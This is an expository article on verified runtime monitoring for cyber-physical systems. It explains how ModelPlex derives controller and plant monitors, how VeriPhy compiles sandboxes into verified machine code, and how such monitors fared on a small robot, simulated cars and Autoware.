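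Engineers had used a similar arrangement called Simplex since the 1990s, in which a trusted controller takes over from an experimental one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs in that it derives its monitors from the verified model, proves them correct, and checks the physical behaviour as well as the control decisions.

Mitsch and Platzer's simulation of a water tank shows what each monitor catches. The controller ran every 2 seconds, and they made it choose an excessive inflow in its third cycle. The controller monitor caught this at 4 seconds, before the valve opened, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, they let the water rise slightly faster than the commanded flow. Because the controller's choice was fine, only the model monitor detected this disturbance, at 14 seconds. The disturbance was small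 enough for the fallback to keep the tank from overflowing. A model monitor on its own would also have caught the excessive inflow, but one cycle later.

Mitsch and Platzer point out two mistakes that are easy to make when writing such monitors by hand. The first is to copy the clause *t*⁺ = 0 into the model monitor because the tank's program sets its stopwatch to 0. The stopwatch keeps running while the water flows, so the correct clause is 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε. The second is to check that the water level is non-negative only at the end of a step, when the model also requires it at the beginning. Platzer's slides give a monitor for a bouncing ball that compares height and speed through conservation of energy. Energy depends on the square of the speed, so a ball that falls at 3 metres per second and then rises at 3 metres per second at the same height, without having touched the ground, satisfies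 the energy equation. The monitor therefore needs a further clause requiring that the upward speed only decrease between bounces.

### Why the exact trajectory is too strict

The same derivation with the motion left in gives the corridor robot's model monitor. It keeps the choice between driving and stopping and adds

*d*⁺ = *d* − *v*⁺*t*⁺ ∧ 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε.

A robot that starts 10 centimetres from the obstacle and drives toward it at 20 centimetres per second should be exactly 8 centimetres away after a tenth of a second. If the laser measures 7.9, a monitor that checks for exact equality raises an alarm, although nothing has gone wrong. Real measurements almost never satisfy an equation exactly, so this monitor would raise a false alarm in nearly every cycle.

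Bohrer and colleagues solve this by looking at what the safety proof actually used. The proof never needed the exact position, only the condition *d* ≥ *v*(ε − *t*). Their plant monitor checks that condition on the measured values:

0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε ∧ *d*⁺ ≥ *v*(ε − *t*⁺).

Here *v* is the speed at which the robot has been driving. In the example, the right-hand side is 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 centimetres, so a reading of 7.9 passes. The check is enough for safety for the same reason as in the corridor proof, except that here the controller monitor rules out negative speeds. Bohrer and colleagues prove more generally that after a decision that passed the controller monitor, any motion that passes the plant monitor preserves the invariant.

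The plant monitor accepts many readings that the model rules out. A reading of 3 centimetres also passes, although it would mean that the robot had driven 7 centimetres in a tenth of a second or that the obstacle had moved. Safety does not require an alarm in this case, because the robot still has enough room to reach its next decision. But a series of such readings would be strong evidence that the model is wrong, and the plant monitor would not report it. The exact model monitor would, and Mitsch and Platzer recommend treating frequent violations as a sign that the model needs revising. An engineer could reasonably log violations of the exact monitor for that purpose and let only the plant monitor stop the robot.

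The relaxed check also gives less warning the later it runs. As *t*⁺ approaches ε, the right-hand side approaches zero, so a measurement at the very end of the cycle only checks that *d*⁺ ≥ 0. If the obstacle has moved during that cycle, the alarm may come after the collision. Bohrer and colleagues note that a proved fallback is available only when the controller monitor fails. If the plant monitor fails, the machine can raise an alarm and make a best-effort response, but no theorem covers the result, because the fallback's proof also relied on the physical assumptions.

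### What happens between two readings

Sensors take readings at intervals, so a collision could happen between two readings without showing up in either. Suppose a robot measures 10 centimetres to an obstacle, drives towards it at 20 centimetres per second, and measures 5.6 centimetres 0.22 seconds later. Both readings fit the model, but they would also fit a robot that shot forward, hit the obstacle and bounced back to 5.6 centimetres.

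To do that, the robot would have had to cover 15.6 centimetres in 0.22 seconds, an average of about 71 centimetres per second. If the engineers know that neither the robot nor the obstacle can move nearly that fast, they can rule this out. Mitsch and Platzer show that some knowledge of this kind is necessary, because without a bound on how far the real motion can deviate from the model, no method can guarantee anything about the states between samples. Without such a bound, their monitors are still correct tests at the sampling points, but when a test fails, the system can only try to limit the damage as early as possible.

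The prediction monitor uses such a bound to act in advance. Its formula combines both kinds of claim. A diamond requires that the model could have made this decision, and a box inside it requires that every motion within the permitted deviation keeps the invariant until the next decision. For the corridor robot, suppose the gap may close up to δ faster than the commanded speed, because of slipping wheels or a creeping obstacle. The robot can then lose at most ε(*v*⁺ + δ) of its distance in one cycle, so the prediction monitor adds the condition

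*d* ≥ ε(*v*⁺ + δ).

With δ = 5 centimetres per second, a robot 6 centimetres away may no longer drive at 25 centimetres per second, which would need 6.6 centimetres, but it may drive at 20, which needs 5.5. If the prediction monitor passed in one cycle and the model monitor finds a deviation in the next, the robot is still safe as long as the deviation stayed within the bound.

This guarantee covers only the next cycle. In the worst case, the robot in the example uses up its whole margin and ends the cycle right next to the obstacle. If the obstacle keeps creeping forward, even stopping no longer helps, because a stationary robot needs 1.1 centimetres to pass the same check. To keep the robot safe through any number of such cycles, engineers have to include the deviation in the model they prove safe.

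### Noisy and missing measurements

Mitsch and Platzer show how to do that for the water tank. Their extended model has a sensor that is wrong by at most *u*, a valve whose flow can exceed the command by a factor of at most *d*, and a clock that can run slow by at most a fraction *c*. The largest permitted inflow drops from (*m* − *x*)/ε to

(*m* − *x*ₛ − *u*)(1 − *c*)/(*d*ε),

where *x*ₛ is the measured level. Take a half-full tank with *m* = 1, a cycle of 2 seconds, a sensor error of 0.05, a flow error of 10% and a clock error of 1%. The controller may then fill at about 0.20 per second, where the ideal model allowed 0.25. In return the monitor becomes more tolerant. It accepts a step if some average disturbance within the stated limits explains the measurements, so ordinary noise no longer sets off the fallback. Larger limits mean fewer false alarms and less freedom for the controller.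 Somebody also has to supply the limits, and if the sensor is wrong by more than *u*, the proof rests on a false assumption.

The check is harder when the machine cannot measure a quantity, or can measure it only roughly, because the theorem about chains of steps assumes that the whole state is known at each reading. The monitor can instead check whether some value of the hidden quantity would explain each step, but two consecutive steps may need different values, and then they do not join into one run of the model. Suppose the robot stands still and its laser can be wrong by 1 centimetre either way. It reads 10, 9, 8 and 7 centimetres. A true distance of 9.5 explains the first two readings, 8.5 explains the second and third, and 7.5 explains the last two. Every consecutive pair passes, but no single distance explains all four readings, so the obstacle must be approaching. To detect this,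 the monitor has to keep track of the range of distances that are still possible. That range is 9 to 11 centimetres after the first reading, 9 to 10 after the second, and only 9 after the third. The fourth reading rules out 9 as well.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) addresses systems that sensors observe only in part. The 2019 overview says that this uncertainty makes monitors even more subtle, but that the ModelPlex method carries over. The difficulty grows when a learned component supplies the measurements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, lists what a designer has to settle before deriving a monitor: which variables and events are observable, how much history to keep, how to represent uncertainty, and under what conditions the monitor can reliably detect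 a violation. A monitor also depends on the software that turns raw sensor data into those variables. If a network that reads camera images wrongly reports an empty corridor, the monitor will do its arithmetic correctly and still let the robot drive.

### How large the monitors are

In the 2016 article, Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for five systems that they and their colleagues had already proved safe. They measured the size of the monitors by counting the arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in each formula. They also compared KeYmaera X with their earlier method in the older prover KeYmaera.

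| System | Controller monitor, KeYmaera X | Time to derive it, KeYmaera X | Controller monitor, older prover | Model monitor, older prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 12 | 0.3 s | 20 | 32 |
| Cruise control | 78 | 3.3 s | 84 | 1,111 |
| Ground robot | 108 | 23.4 s | 121 | none |
| Speed limit control | 163 | 2.1 s | 2,452 | 19,850 |
| European Train Control System | none | none | 153 | none |

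The controller monitors from KeYmaera X are small enough for a modest processor to evaluate in every cycle. The older method split the proof into many branches that repeated similar conditions. Mathematica then had to simplify the result, and because that simplification was unverified, the prover had to check the final formula again. This took more than 1,000 seconds for cruise control and the robot. KeYmaera X rewrites the formula in one place, so it needs no outside simplification and produces the correctness proof along the way. Mitsch and Platzer also prove that the derivation always succeeds for models that have no nested loops and whose differential equations have simple solutions.

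The results for physical motion are much more limited. KeYmaera X could not yet handle most differential equations inside diamond formulas, so the only model monitor it produced was for the water tank and had 58 operators. The one prediction monitor in the evaluation was also for the tank, and deriving it in the older prover took 31 manual steps. The evaluation includes only a controller monitor for the ground robot, which moves along curves whose equations have no simple solution. This is another reason to use the relaxed plant monitor, which takes its conditions from the safety proof and does not need a solution to the equations.

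Mitsch and Platzer ran monitors only for the simulated tank, so their article doesn't measure how often false alarms would interrupt a real machine. The article also goes only as far as a formula about real numbers, which must still be translated into machine code. Mitsch and Platzer describe that translation as conceptually straightforward but technically difficult in languages like C.

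## How does VeriPhy carry the proof down to machine code?

VeriPhy turns ModelPlex's monitors into a program that reads the sensors, computes with numbers of limited size and commands the motors. It also proves that program correct. An engineer supplies an unverified controller and a hybrid program with a finished KeYmaera X proof, and gets back an executable for ARM or x64 processors.

Bohrer and colleagues connect the proof to the machine code with four theorems, each about a more concrete version of the control program than the one before. Two of the provers involved, Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, are general-purpose systems that people also use to check ordinary mathematics and software.

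| Version of the program | Numbers | Prover | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox in dL | real numbers | KeYmaera X | every run ends in a safe state |
| Same sandbox, machine arithmetic | 32-bit intervals | Isabelle/HOL | every run matches a run on real numbers |
| CakeML program | 32-bit intervals | HOL4 | every run matches a run of the interval sandbox, unless a check on the surroundings fails |
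| Machine code | 32-bit intervals | HOL4 | it behaves like the CakeML program, unless memory runs out |

### The sandbox and its theorem

VeriPhy first builds the sandbox as a hybrid program. For the corridor robot it has this form, where `ctrlMon` stands for the controller monitor from the previous section:

```
V := *; ε := *; d := *; t := *;         read the first values
?(d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0);               check the starting assumptions
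( t⁺ := *; v⁺ := *; d⁺ := d;            run the external controller
  ( ?ctrlMon  ∪  t⁺ := 0; v⁺ := 0 );    accept its proposal, or stop
  t := t⁺; v := v⁺;                     send the command to the motors
  d⁺ := *; t⁺ := *;                     read the sensors
  ?(0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺));       check the motion
  d := d⁺; t := t⁺ )*                   store the readings and repeat
```

The program represents the neural network only by the assignments `t⁺ := *` and `v⁺ := *`, which can set the variables to any number, so a safety theorem about the program covers every number that any controller could return.

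The sandbox theorem guarantees that if a model has been proved safe with a loop invariant, every run of the corresponding sandbox ends in a safe state, which for the robot means *d* ≥ 0. The proof follows one pass of the loop from a state in which the invariant holds. If a proposal passes the controller monitor, the model's own controller could have made the same choice. The fallback also passes that monitor, since *v*⁺ = 0, *t*⁺ = 0 and *d*⁺ = *d* satisfy every clause. The motors therefore receive a command within the control envelope whichever branch the sandbox takes. After such a command, any reading that passes the plant monitor satisfies the invariant again, and the next pass can begin.

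The sandbox replaces the model's differential equation for the robot's motion with a step that takes two new readings and tests them, so the theorem concerns only the moments of measurement. If the obstacle suddenly moves toward the robot and the reading fails the test, dL discards the run and the theorem does not cover it.

### One pass through the loop

The robot's program measures time in milliseconds, speed in millimetres per second and distance in micrometres. One millimetre per second for one millisecond is exactly one micrometre, so the program can multiply speed by time without converting or rounding. With ε = 220 and *V* = 250, the robot needs 220 × 250 = 55,000 micrometres of free space before it may drive, which is the same 5.5 centimetres as before.

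Suppose the stored distance is 90,000 and the network proposes a speed of 180. The controller monitor accepts the speed because 90,000 is above 55,000 and 180 is below 250, and the motors receive 180. The next reading arrives 200 milliseconds later, when the robot has covered 36,000 micrometres and is 54,000 away. The plant monitor requires a distance of at least 180 × (220 − 200) = 3,600, so the program stores the reading and starts again.

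The network proposes 180 again. The distance is now one millimetre short of the threshold, so the controller monitor rejects the proposal and the sandbox sends 0. The robot now stands 5.4 centimetres from the obstacle and will stay there until the obstacle moves away, whatever the network proposes.

### Intervals and a third truth value

For each variable, the generated program stores two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound on the true value. When it does arithmetic on these pairs, it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true result cannot fall outside the computed interval.

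The largest signed 32-bit integer is about 2.1 billion, and results beyond that are a well-known source of accidents. For example, a train's controller might be allowed to accelerate only if the square of its speed is below some multiple of the remaining distance. At 50 metres per second, or 50,000 millimetres per second, the square is 2.5 billion. Signed 32-bit arithmetic typically wraps this around to about −1.8 billion, which is smaller than any distance, so the check would let the train accelerate all the way to the point it must not pass.

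VeriPhy's arithmetic calculates with 64 bits and then checks whether the result fits. If it does not, the program replaces it with a reserved value that stands for infinity. The train's check then cannot succeed, so the train brakes. This is safe but hardly useful, because with these units the train would brake at every speed above about 46 metres per second, and an engineer would have to choose coarser units. The robot never gets near the limit, since its longest distance in the experiments, 75 centimetres, needs only 20 bits.

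Bohrer (2019) published this part as a separate Isabelle/HOL library, *Interval Arithmetic on 32-bit Words*. According to the comments in one of its files, *Theory Interval_Word32*, most of the effort went into edge cases. The library uses 2³¹ − 1 and its negative for the two infinities. It leaves −2³¹ unused, because that number has no positive counterpart in the range and would complicate every negation.

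Comparing two intervals can give true, false or unknown. Bohrer and colleagues illustrate this in their slides with a machine that has only whole numbers, so it places π between 3 and 4 and *e* between 2 and 3. The comparison π < *e* is false because π is at least 3 and *e* is at most 3. The comparison π < *e* + 3 is true because π is at most 4 and *e* + 3 is at least 5, while π < *e* + 1 is unknown because both sides lie between 3 and 4.

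Now suppose that a sensor places the obstacle somewhere between 5.2 and 5.8 centimetres away. The threshold of 5.5 lies inside that range, so the condition *d* ≥ ε*V* is unknown. The controller monitor combines it with other conditions as in the formula

*v*⁺ = 0 ∨ (*d* ≥ ε*V* ∧ 0 ≤ *v*⁺ ≤ *V*).

For a proposed speed of 180, the left side is false and the right side is "unknown and true", which is unknown, so the whole formula is unknown. For a proposed speed of 300, the right side is "unknown and false", which is false however far away the obstacle is. For a proposed speed of 0, the left side is true, so the whole formula is true whatever the distance.

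When the monitor's result is unknown, the sandbox stops the robot, just as it does when the result is false. The hybrid program allows this because it permits the fallback in every pass. If it permitted the fallback only when the monitor's formula is false, the robot would have no permitted action in the unknown case, because the sandbox cannot establish whether the formula is true or false.

The second theorem of the chain assumes that the true value of every variable lies in its interval. Then the true value of every arithmetic expression lies in the interval that the program computes for it, and whenever the program evaluates a formula as true or false, that result is correct. The theorem makes no claim about formulas that evaluate to unknown. So for every run of the sandbox on intervals, there is a run on real numbers whose values lie inside those intervals, and the sandbox theorem already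 covers that run.

Interval arithmetic is sometimes more pessimistic than necessary. If *x* lies between 1 and 3, then *x* + 1 lies between 2 and 4. Because these ranges overlap, the comparison *x* < *x* + 1 comes out unknown, although it is true for every number. The rule compares only the two ranges, without using the fact that both sides contain the same *x*.

### Exact sensors

The published VeriPhy does not use the intervals to account for sensor error. The generated program turns a reading of 56,000 into the interval from 56,000 to 56,000, and the theorem assumes that the reading is exact. With exact readings and whole-number units, all the robot's sums and products are exact and none of its checks comes out unknown, so for this robot the interval arithmetic mainly guards against overflow.

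The robot's laser, however, can be off by as much as 3 centimetres. If the obstacle is 3 centimetres away and the laser reports 6, the monitor permits full speed, at which the robot covers 5.5 centimetres before the next decision. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because one of the theorem's assumptions was false. Representing the reading as an interval from 3 to 9 centimetres would have made the result of the check unknown and stopped the robot, but the robot could then drive only when the laser reports at least 8.5 centimetres.

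Bohrer and colleagues mention that wider intervals could in principle represent such errors. Using them would probably also require some redesign, because the controller monitor includes the clause *d*⁺ = *d*. If two quantities are each known only to lie between 3 and 9 centimetres, comparing their ranges can never show that they are equal, so the monitor would reject everything.

### Why three provers?

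KeYmaera X is good at proving hybrid programs safe, but it can only manipulate dL formulas by dL's rules. It cannot express the claim that a formula is true whenever a 32-bit calculation gives "true", because that claim is about what formulas mean. HOL4 has the verified compiler, CakeML, but it had no theory of hybrid programs. Isabelle/HOL filled the gap between them with a formalisation of dL, libraries for machine numbers, and libraries for calculus, which any theory of differential equations needs. At the time, though, its own verified route to CakeML could not yet reach machine code.

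The formalisation comes from *Differential Dynamic Logic* (Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues, 2017), which defines the meaning of hybrid programs in Isabelle/HOL and proves that dL's axioms and rules are correct under that definition. For VeriPhy, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues added about 7,000 lines to cover features that practical proofs need, such as arbitrary assignments and systems of differential equations.

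To transfer a theorem to Isabelle/HOL, KeYmaera X exports a proof term, which records every step of the proof. Assuming the theorem in Isabelle/HOL without this record would require trusting that both programs interpret the formula in the same way. A checker replays the steps and returns the theorem they establish, or nothing if a step is invalid. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that if the checker accepts a proof term and the term's arithmetic claims are true, the theorem it returns is correct.

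The paper's sandbox proofs have around 200,000 steps each, and tests with shorter proofs suggested that replaying one inside Isabelle/HOL would take days. Bohrer and colleagues therefore rewrote the checker's definitions in HOL4, which can translate them into CakeML code and prove the translation correct. They compiled the result into a stand-alone program that re-checks the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds.

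With this second check, a mistake in KeYmaera X's core would lead to a false safety theorem only if the check also wrongly accepted the same proof. Only the first theorem needs a new proof for each machine. The theorems about intervals, the CakeML program and the compiler hold for all sandboxes, so an engineer with a new train or robot does not have to work in Isabelle/HOL or HOL4.

### From the sandbox to a program

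CakeML is a version of the functional programming language ML. The sandbox's CakeML program follows the hybrid program almost line by line. Wherever the hybrid program leaves a value open, the CakeML program calls an external function. The six external functions read the robot's constants, read the sensors, get a proposal from the untrusted controller, command the motors, check whether the loop should stop, and report a violation.

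The engineer has to supply these functions, typically in C. For the robot's sensors, the engineer adds two driver calls to a prepared stub, one for the distance and one for the time. About 150 lines of HOL4 specify what the six functions must do. The specification includes a record of the world's true state, and the sensor function must return exactly the values in that record. The specification does not constrain the stop function's result, which may depend on, for example, a button press or a low battery.

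The third theorem assumes that the stop function eventually answers "stop". The program then ends in one of three ways:

- The first readings violate the starting assumptions, and the program ends without sending any command.
- The loop continues until the stop request, and everything it did matches a run of the interval sandbox.
- The loop matches a run of the interval sandbox up to some pass, in which the program sends one more command and the plant monitor then rejects the next reading.

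In the third case, the program reports the violation the first time the plant monitor fails, counting an unknown result as a failure. It then exits the loop and returns control to the engineer's own unverified code.

The fourth theorem extends the same three cases to the machine code and adds another, in which the program runs out of memory and exits. This can happen because ML programs allocate memory as they run. A garbage collector reclaims what they no longer need, but it also affects timing. If a pause stretched one pass of the loop to 230 milliseconds, the clause *t*⁺ ≤ ε would fail, and the program would report a violation although the robot had moved just as the model predicts. Bohrer and colleagues therefore make the program collect its garbage at the end of every pass, which takes a negligible and predictable amount of time because each pass uses little memory.

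*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) lists two alternatives to verifying the whole compiler. The compiler can attach annotations that a separate program uses to check a proof about the output, or one can prove each output correct after compiling it. The report also describes a tool that proves that monitors written in Copilot, a language NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers, produce the same outputs as the C code generated from them. Bohrer and colleagues decided against the second method because it can be brittle. An earlier project, High-Assurance SPIRAL, had turned ModelPlex monitors into fast x64 code, but without a proof that covered the arithmetic and the compilation.

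### What the whole chain guarantees

Put together, the four theorems yield a corollary about the physical robot. When the loop stops, the robot's true state is safe, provided that all of the following hold:

- The model has a safety proof by a loop invariant, and the robot's first readings satisfy its starting assumptions.
- The plant monitor never fails during the run.
- The program does not run out of memory.
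- The sensors report true values, and the motors and the other external functions behave as specified.
- The loop eventually stops.
- The assumptions of CakeML's own correctness theorem hold, for example about how the processor executes instructions.

The paper's conclusion gives a shorter version, in which the system remains safe as long as the executable reports no violation. This omits most of this list. For example, a program reports no plant violation if it has run out of memory or if its laser always reads 2 metres.

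The corollary requires the loop to stop, even though the safety proof covers unlimited time. This is because the corollary describes the state in which a program ends, and a program that never ends has no such state. In practice this is a minor restriction, because the stop request may come after any pass and its timing does not change what the program does before then. One can therefore apply the corollary to each pass of a long drive as though it were the last.

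Running out of memory is more serious, because it can happen while the robot is moving. If the motors hold their last speed command, the robot keeps driving without any checks. An engineer would want a separate device that cuts the power when commands stop arriving, but VeriPhy's theorems do not cover it.

### What one still has to trust

| Must be correct | What a fault could do | What limits the risk, or could remove it |
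|---|---|---|
| Cores of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, about 12,000 lines | accept a false theorem | wide use; a false safety proof for the model would also have to get past KeYmaera X |
| Hand translation of definitions from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4 | give the same formula different meanings in the two provers | OpenTheory, a format for exchanging theorems between provers |
| Parser that reads the exported proof | make the checker establish a different theorem | the checker prints its theorem, and a person can compare |
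| Arithmetic solver | declare a false inequality true | verified solvers |
| Drivers for sensors and motors | feed the monitors wrong numbers | calibration and testing |
| Memory isolation of the untrusted controller | let the controller overwrite the sandbox's data | verified isolation, an active research area in 2018 |

The last row matters when the controller is a large neural network that runs on complicated library code. If a bug in that code overwrote the stored ε with 0, the threshold ε*V* would also become 0, and the controller monitor would permit full speed at any distance. The plant monitor would reject the elapsed time at the next reading, but by then the robot would have driven for a fifth of a second.

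Researchers have since worked on the arithmetic row. The task is to decide statements about all real numbers, such as "for every *x*, either *xy*² > 0 or *x*² + *y*² > 0". A quantifier elimination algorithm replaces such a statement with an equivalent one without *x*, here *y*² > 0. *Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic* (Scharager, Cordwell and colleagues, 2021) calls KeYmaera X's reliance on outside solvers for this task a "weak link" in an otherwise trustworthy proof.

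They verified a method for statements in which the variable to be removed appears at most squared. The method solves for the points where the expressions change sign and tests one representative point in each stretch between them. They exported the method from Isabelle/HOL as ordinary code and ran it on 378 benchmark problems. It solved 304, compared with 322 for Wolfram Engine's version of the same technique and 191 for a tool called SMT-RAT, while the best general solvers solved almost all. The comparison also found 137 inconsistencies in the other solvers combined. Errors in such software therefore do occur in practice, but the total does not show how often the two solvers behind KeYmaera X are wrong.

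*A Verified Decision Procedure for Univariate Real Arithmetic with the BKR Algorithm* (2021) pursued the same aim with a verified method for problems with a single variable. *A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL* (Kosaian, Tan and Platzer, 2022) extended the method to any number of variables. The extended algorithm can settle every question of the kind that KeYmaera X sends to its solvers. Another team had earlier verified a complete algorithm in the prover Coq, but its running time grows so fast that it is of little practical use. Kosaian and colleagues also regard their contribution as mainly theoretical in terms of efficiency, since their version leaves out some of the shortcuts that would make it fast.

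Verified algorithms for this arithmetic exist, but they have not replaced the commercial solver. A 2026 study of software for self-driving cars, *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, still describes KeYmaera X's automatic arithmetic as running on Wolfram Engine.

*Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a short account of the project, reports that Bohrer's follow-up work rebuilt the method on constructive hybrid games to make it more robust and to support more models. In constructive game logic, a proof can be run as a program, according to *Constructive Hybrid Games in Game Logic*.

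### Safe and standing still

If a faulty version of VeriPhy always evaluated the controller monitor to unknown, the sandbox would reject every proposal and send 0 in every pass, so the robot would never move. All the theorems would still hold, because the interval theorem does not cover unknown results, the hybrid program allows the fallback in every pass, and a stationary robot passes the plant monitor as long as the obstacle does not reach it.

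This is possible because the theorems show that the CakeML program could have done whatever the machine code does, and that the sandbox permits whatever the CakeML program does, but not that a proposal from inside the control envelope reaches the motors. The CakeML theorem does rule out one kind of useless program, one that hangs, because the program must end in one of the listed ways once the stop request comes.

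One can work out by hand that the corridor robot's sandbox is no stricter than the envelope, because the sandbox's arithmetic is exact. But the envelope forbids some harmless movements, and a sandbox for a machine with noisier sensors or larger numbers would reject more. No sandbox can guarantee progress on its own. If the network always proposes a speed of 0, the sandbox accepts every proposal and the robot never moves.

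## What happened when such controllers ran on vehicles?

A sandbox that rejected every command would satisfy all of VeriPhy's theorems, so researchers need experiments to find out whether a vehicle can still do its job inside one. They have tested formally verified monitors on a small robot in a corridor, on a military robot and a car, and on simulated cars.

### The corridor robot

Bohrer and colleagues ran the corridor sandbox on a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive wheeled robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer. One control cycle took between 180 and 220 milliseconds, so the model sets ε to 0.22 seconds. The robot spent most of that time waiting for its laser, whose only driver was in Python. At full speed, the robot needs 5.5 centimetres of free space with this cycle, but would need only 1.25 with a 50-millisecond cycle. The measured distance already allows for the robot's 2.5-centimetre roll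 after a stop command.

In each run the robot started from rest 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 centimetres per second. Two hand-written programs served as the untrusted controller. Controller A held the chosen speed while there was room and then stopped. Controller B held the chosen speed until the robot was near the obstacle and then jumped to full speed.

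Controller A never violated the monitor. When controller B sped up, the monitor rejected the command and the fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle. The robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away, a thin margin because the laser's error could reach 3 centimetres. Bohrer and colleagues also moved the obstacle. When it moved away, the robot followed and stopped close to the obstacle's final position. When it approached, the robot stopped before reaching it.

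Bohrer and colleagues tested the worst cases only in simulation. In one, a faulty controller commanded full speed from a distance of 50 centimetres onwards. The sandbox allowed this at first, because full speed is safe at that distance, and stopped the robot just before the space ran out. Small sensor disturbances did not trigger the plant monitor. Large disturbances did, as did an obstacle that deliberately drove at the robot, and the sandbox then stopped the robot as a best effort. They write that this kept the robot safe in simulation, but in the plot's caption they describe the same kind of run as a collision caused by the environment. The caption is easier to believe for the hostile obstacle, since a stopped robot can still be hit.

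The real robot was also vulnerable to missed obstacles, because its laser detects an obstacle in only about 94% of readings. If a missed obstacle shows up as a long distance, the plant monitor accepts the reading because it rejects only distances that are too short. If the robot is 6 centimetres from an obstacle and drives at full speed for one cycle, it ends up half a centimetre away, and one missed reading would then be enough to let it drive on.

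Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the monitors do not raise excessive false alarms. They show example runs but give neither a false-alarm rate nor the number of runs.

### A car that accelerates and steers

The corridor model has no acceleration and no curves, and its own developers soon called it overly simplistic. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, replaced it with a model of a car that follows a planned route. A planner supplies waypoints, each with a position, the curvature *k* of the path to it and a range of permitted speeds. The model keeps the car fixed and lets the waypoint move towards it:

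*x*′ = *v*(*ky* − 1), *y*′ = −*vkx*, *v*′ = *a*.

Here *x* is how far ahead the waypoint lies, *y* is how far to the left it lies, and *a* is the acceleration the controller chooses. On a straight road, *k* is 0 and the first equation becomes *x*′ = −*v*, the same as the corridor's equation. Since no real car follows an arc exactly, the model widens each path into a strip, with a tolerance that was 1 metre in the experiments.

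The controller may choose any acceleration that leaves enough room to reach the permitted speed before the waypoint. For example, a car on a straight road at 10 metres per second must slow to 6 by the next waypoint. It can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and its controller chooses a new acceleration ten times a second. The controller may hold the car's speed only if the waypoint is at least 10 metres away, because the car travels 1 metre before the next choice, needs 8 metres to brake and must have 1 metre of tolerance.

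Bohrer and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that the car stays in the strip and that its speed is in the permitted range whenever the car is within the tolerance of the waypoint. The theorem does not cover obstacles, so it still holds if the planner puts a waypoint behind a wall and the car hits the wall.

A second theorem addresses the problem of the robot that never moves. It guarantees that from any reachable state in which the car is moving forward and the waypoint is still ahead, some sequence of accelerations permitted by the envelope brings the car to the waypoint at a permitted speed. It does not guarantee that the controller will choose such a sequence.

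The two proofs needed 279 and 589 manual interactions, mostly to simplify formulas for the automation, which did about 280,000 further steps. VeriPhy then produced the monitors and their machine-code proofs automatically. Bohrer and colleagues tested the monitors in AirSim, a driving simulator whose physics they had not written. They compared a crude controller that switches between hard left and hard right, a smoother one that steers in proportion to its error (a PD controller) at three speed settings, and amateur human drivers. The table gives average speeds and how often the plant monitor failed.

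| Driver | Medium turns | Tight turns | Wide, fast curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left or right | 4.3 m/s, 36.8% | 3.78 m/s, 18.6% | did not finish |
| PD, slowest | 6.32 m/s, 8.23% | 3.95 m/s, 3.95% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| PD, middle | 7.16 m/s, 8.5% | 4.43 m/s, 6.8% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| PD, fastest | 12.6 m/s, 14% | 4.69 m/s, 11% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| Human | 9.92 m/s, 41.3% | 9.66 m/s, 21.1% | 28.9 m/s, 48% |

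The controller monitor's checks rarely failed, with failure rates between 0.1% and 4.7%. The plant monitor's checks failed much more often, because AirSim's car does not move exactly as the model's equations require. Higher speeds made these failures more frequent. On the course with tight turns, the fastest PD setting was about a fifth faster than the slowest and had nearly three times the plant monitor failure rate. The human drivers were twice as fast on that course and had an even higher failure rate.

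Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violation in any run and conclude that well-tuned controllers came close to full compliance everywhere. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the fast course, where the plant monitor failed 66% of the time, so the proof covered only about a third of the driving. The car was also safe during the rest, but the evidence for that comes from simulation rather than the proof. A more accurate model would probably reduce the failures but make the proof harder.

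### Checking a self-driving system from outside

Autoware is an open-source self-driving platform that researchers and companies use on real vehicles. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Daisuke Ishii of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology applied a slightly changed version of the 2019 model to the part of Autoware that computes steering and acceleration. Neither Ishii nor the developers of the proof tools had written the controller.

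Ishii proved the model's safety and liveness properties in KeYmaera X. A more detailed model of Autoware's controller contains trigonometric functions, which make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult, so he showed on paper that the simpler model covers it whenever three conditions hold. A monitor has to check these conditions: the car starts in a suitable state, each steering command keeps the waypoint inside the strip, and each acceleration leaves room to reach the permitted speed.

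Ishii did not prove anything about Autoware's code. He wrote the monitors by hand and ran them on logs of finished simulations, so they could not intervene. He thinks they are lightweight enough to run during driving but leaves that to future work.

The experiment used 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, run in two simulators, a simple one and AWSIM, which has a more detailed physics engine. Tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second fitted Autoware's behaviour well. In the simple simulator, 83.9% of the monitored stretches passed every check and reached their waypoint, compared with 77.3% in AWSIM. In about a tenth of the stretches, the car did not start in a suitable state, so the proof did not apply. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the success rates fell to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM.

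In both simulators and for all 42 combinations of tolerances, every stretch that passed all the checks reached its waypoint. Ishii takes this as confirmation that the monitoring is sound. The liveness theorem guarantees only that a suitable sequence of accelerations exists, but in the experiments Autoware's controller also found one in each of these stretches.

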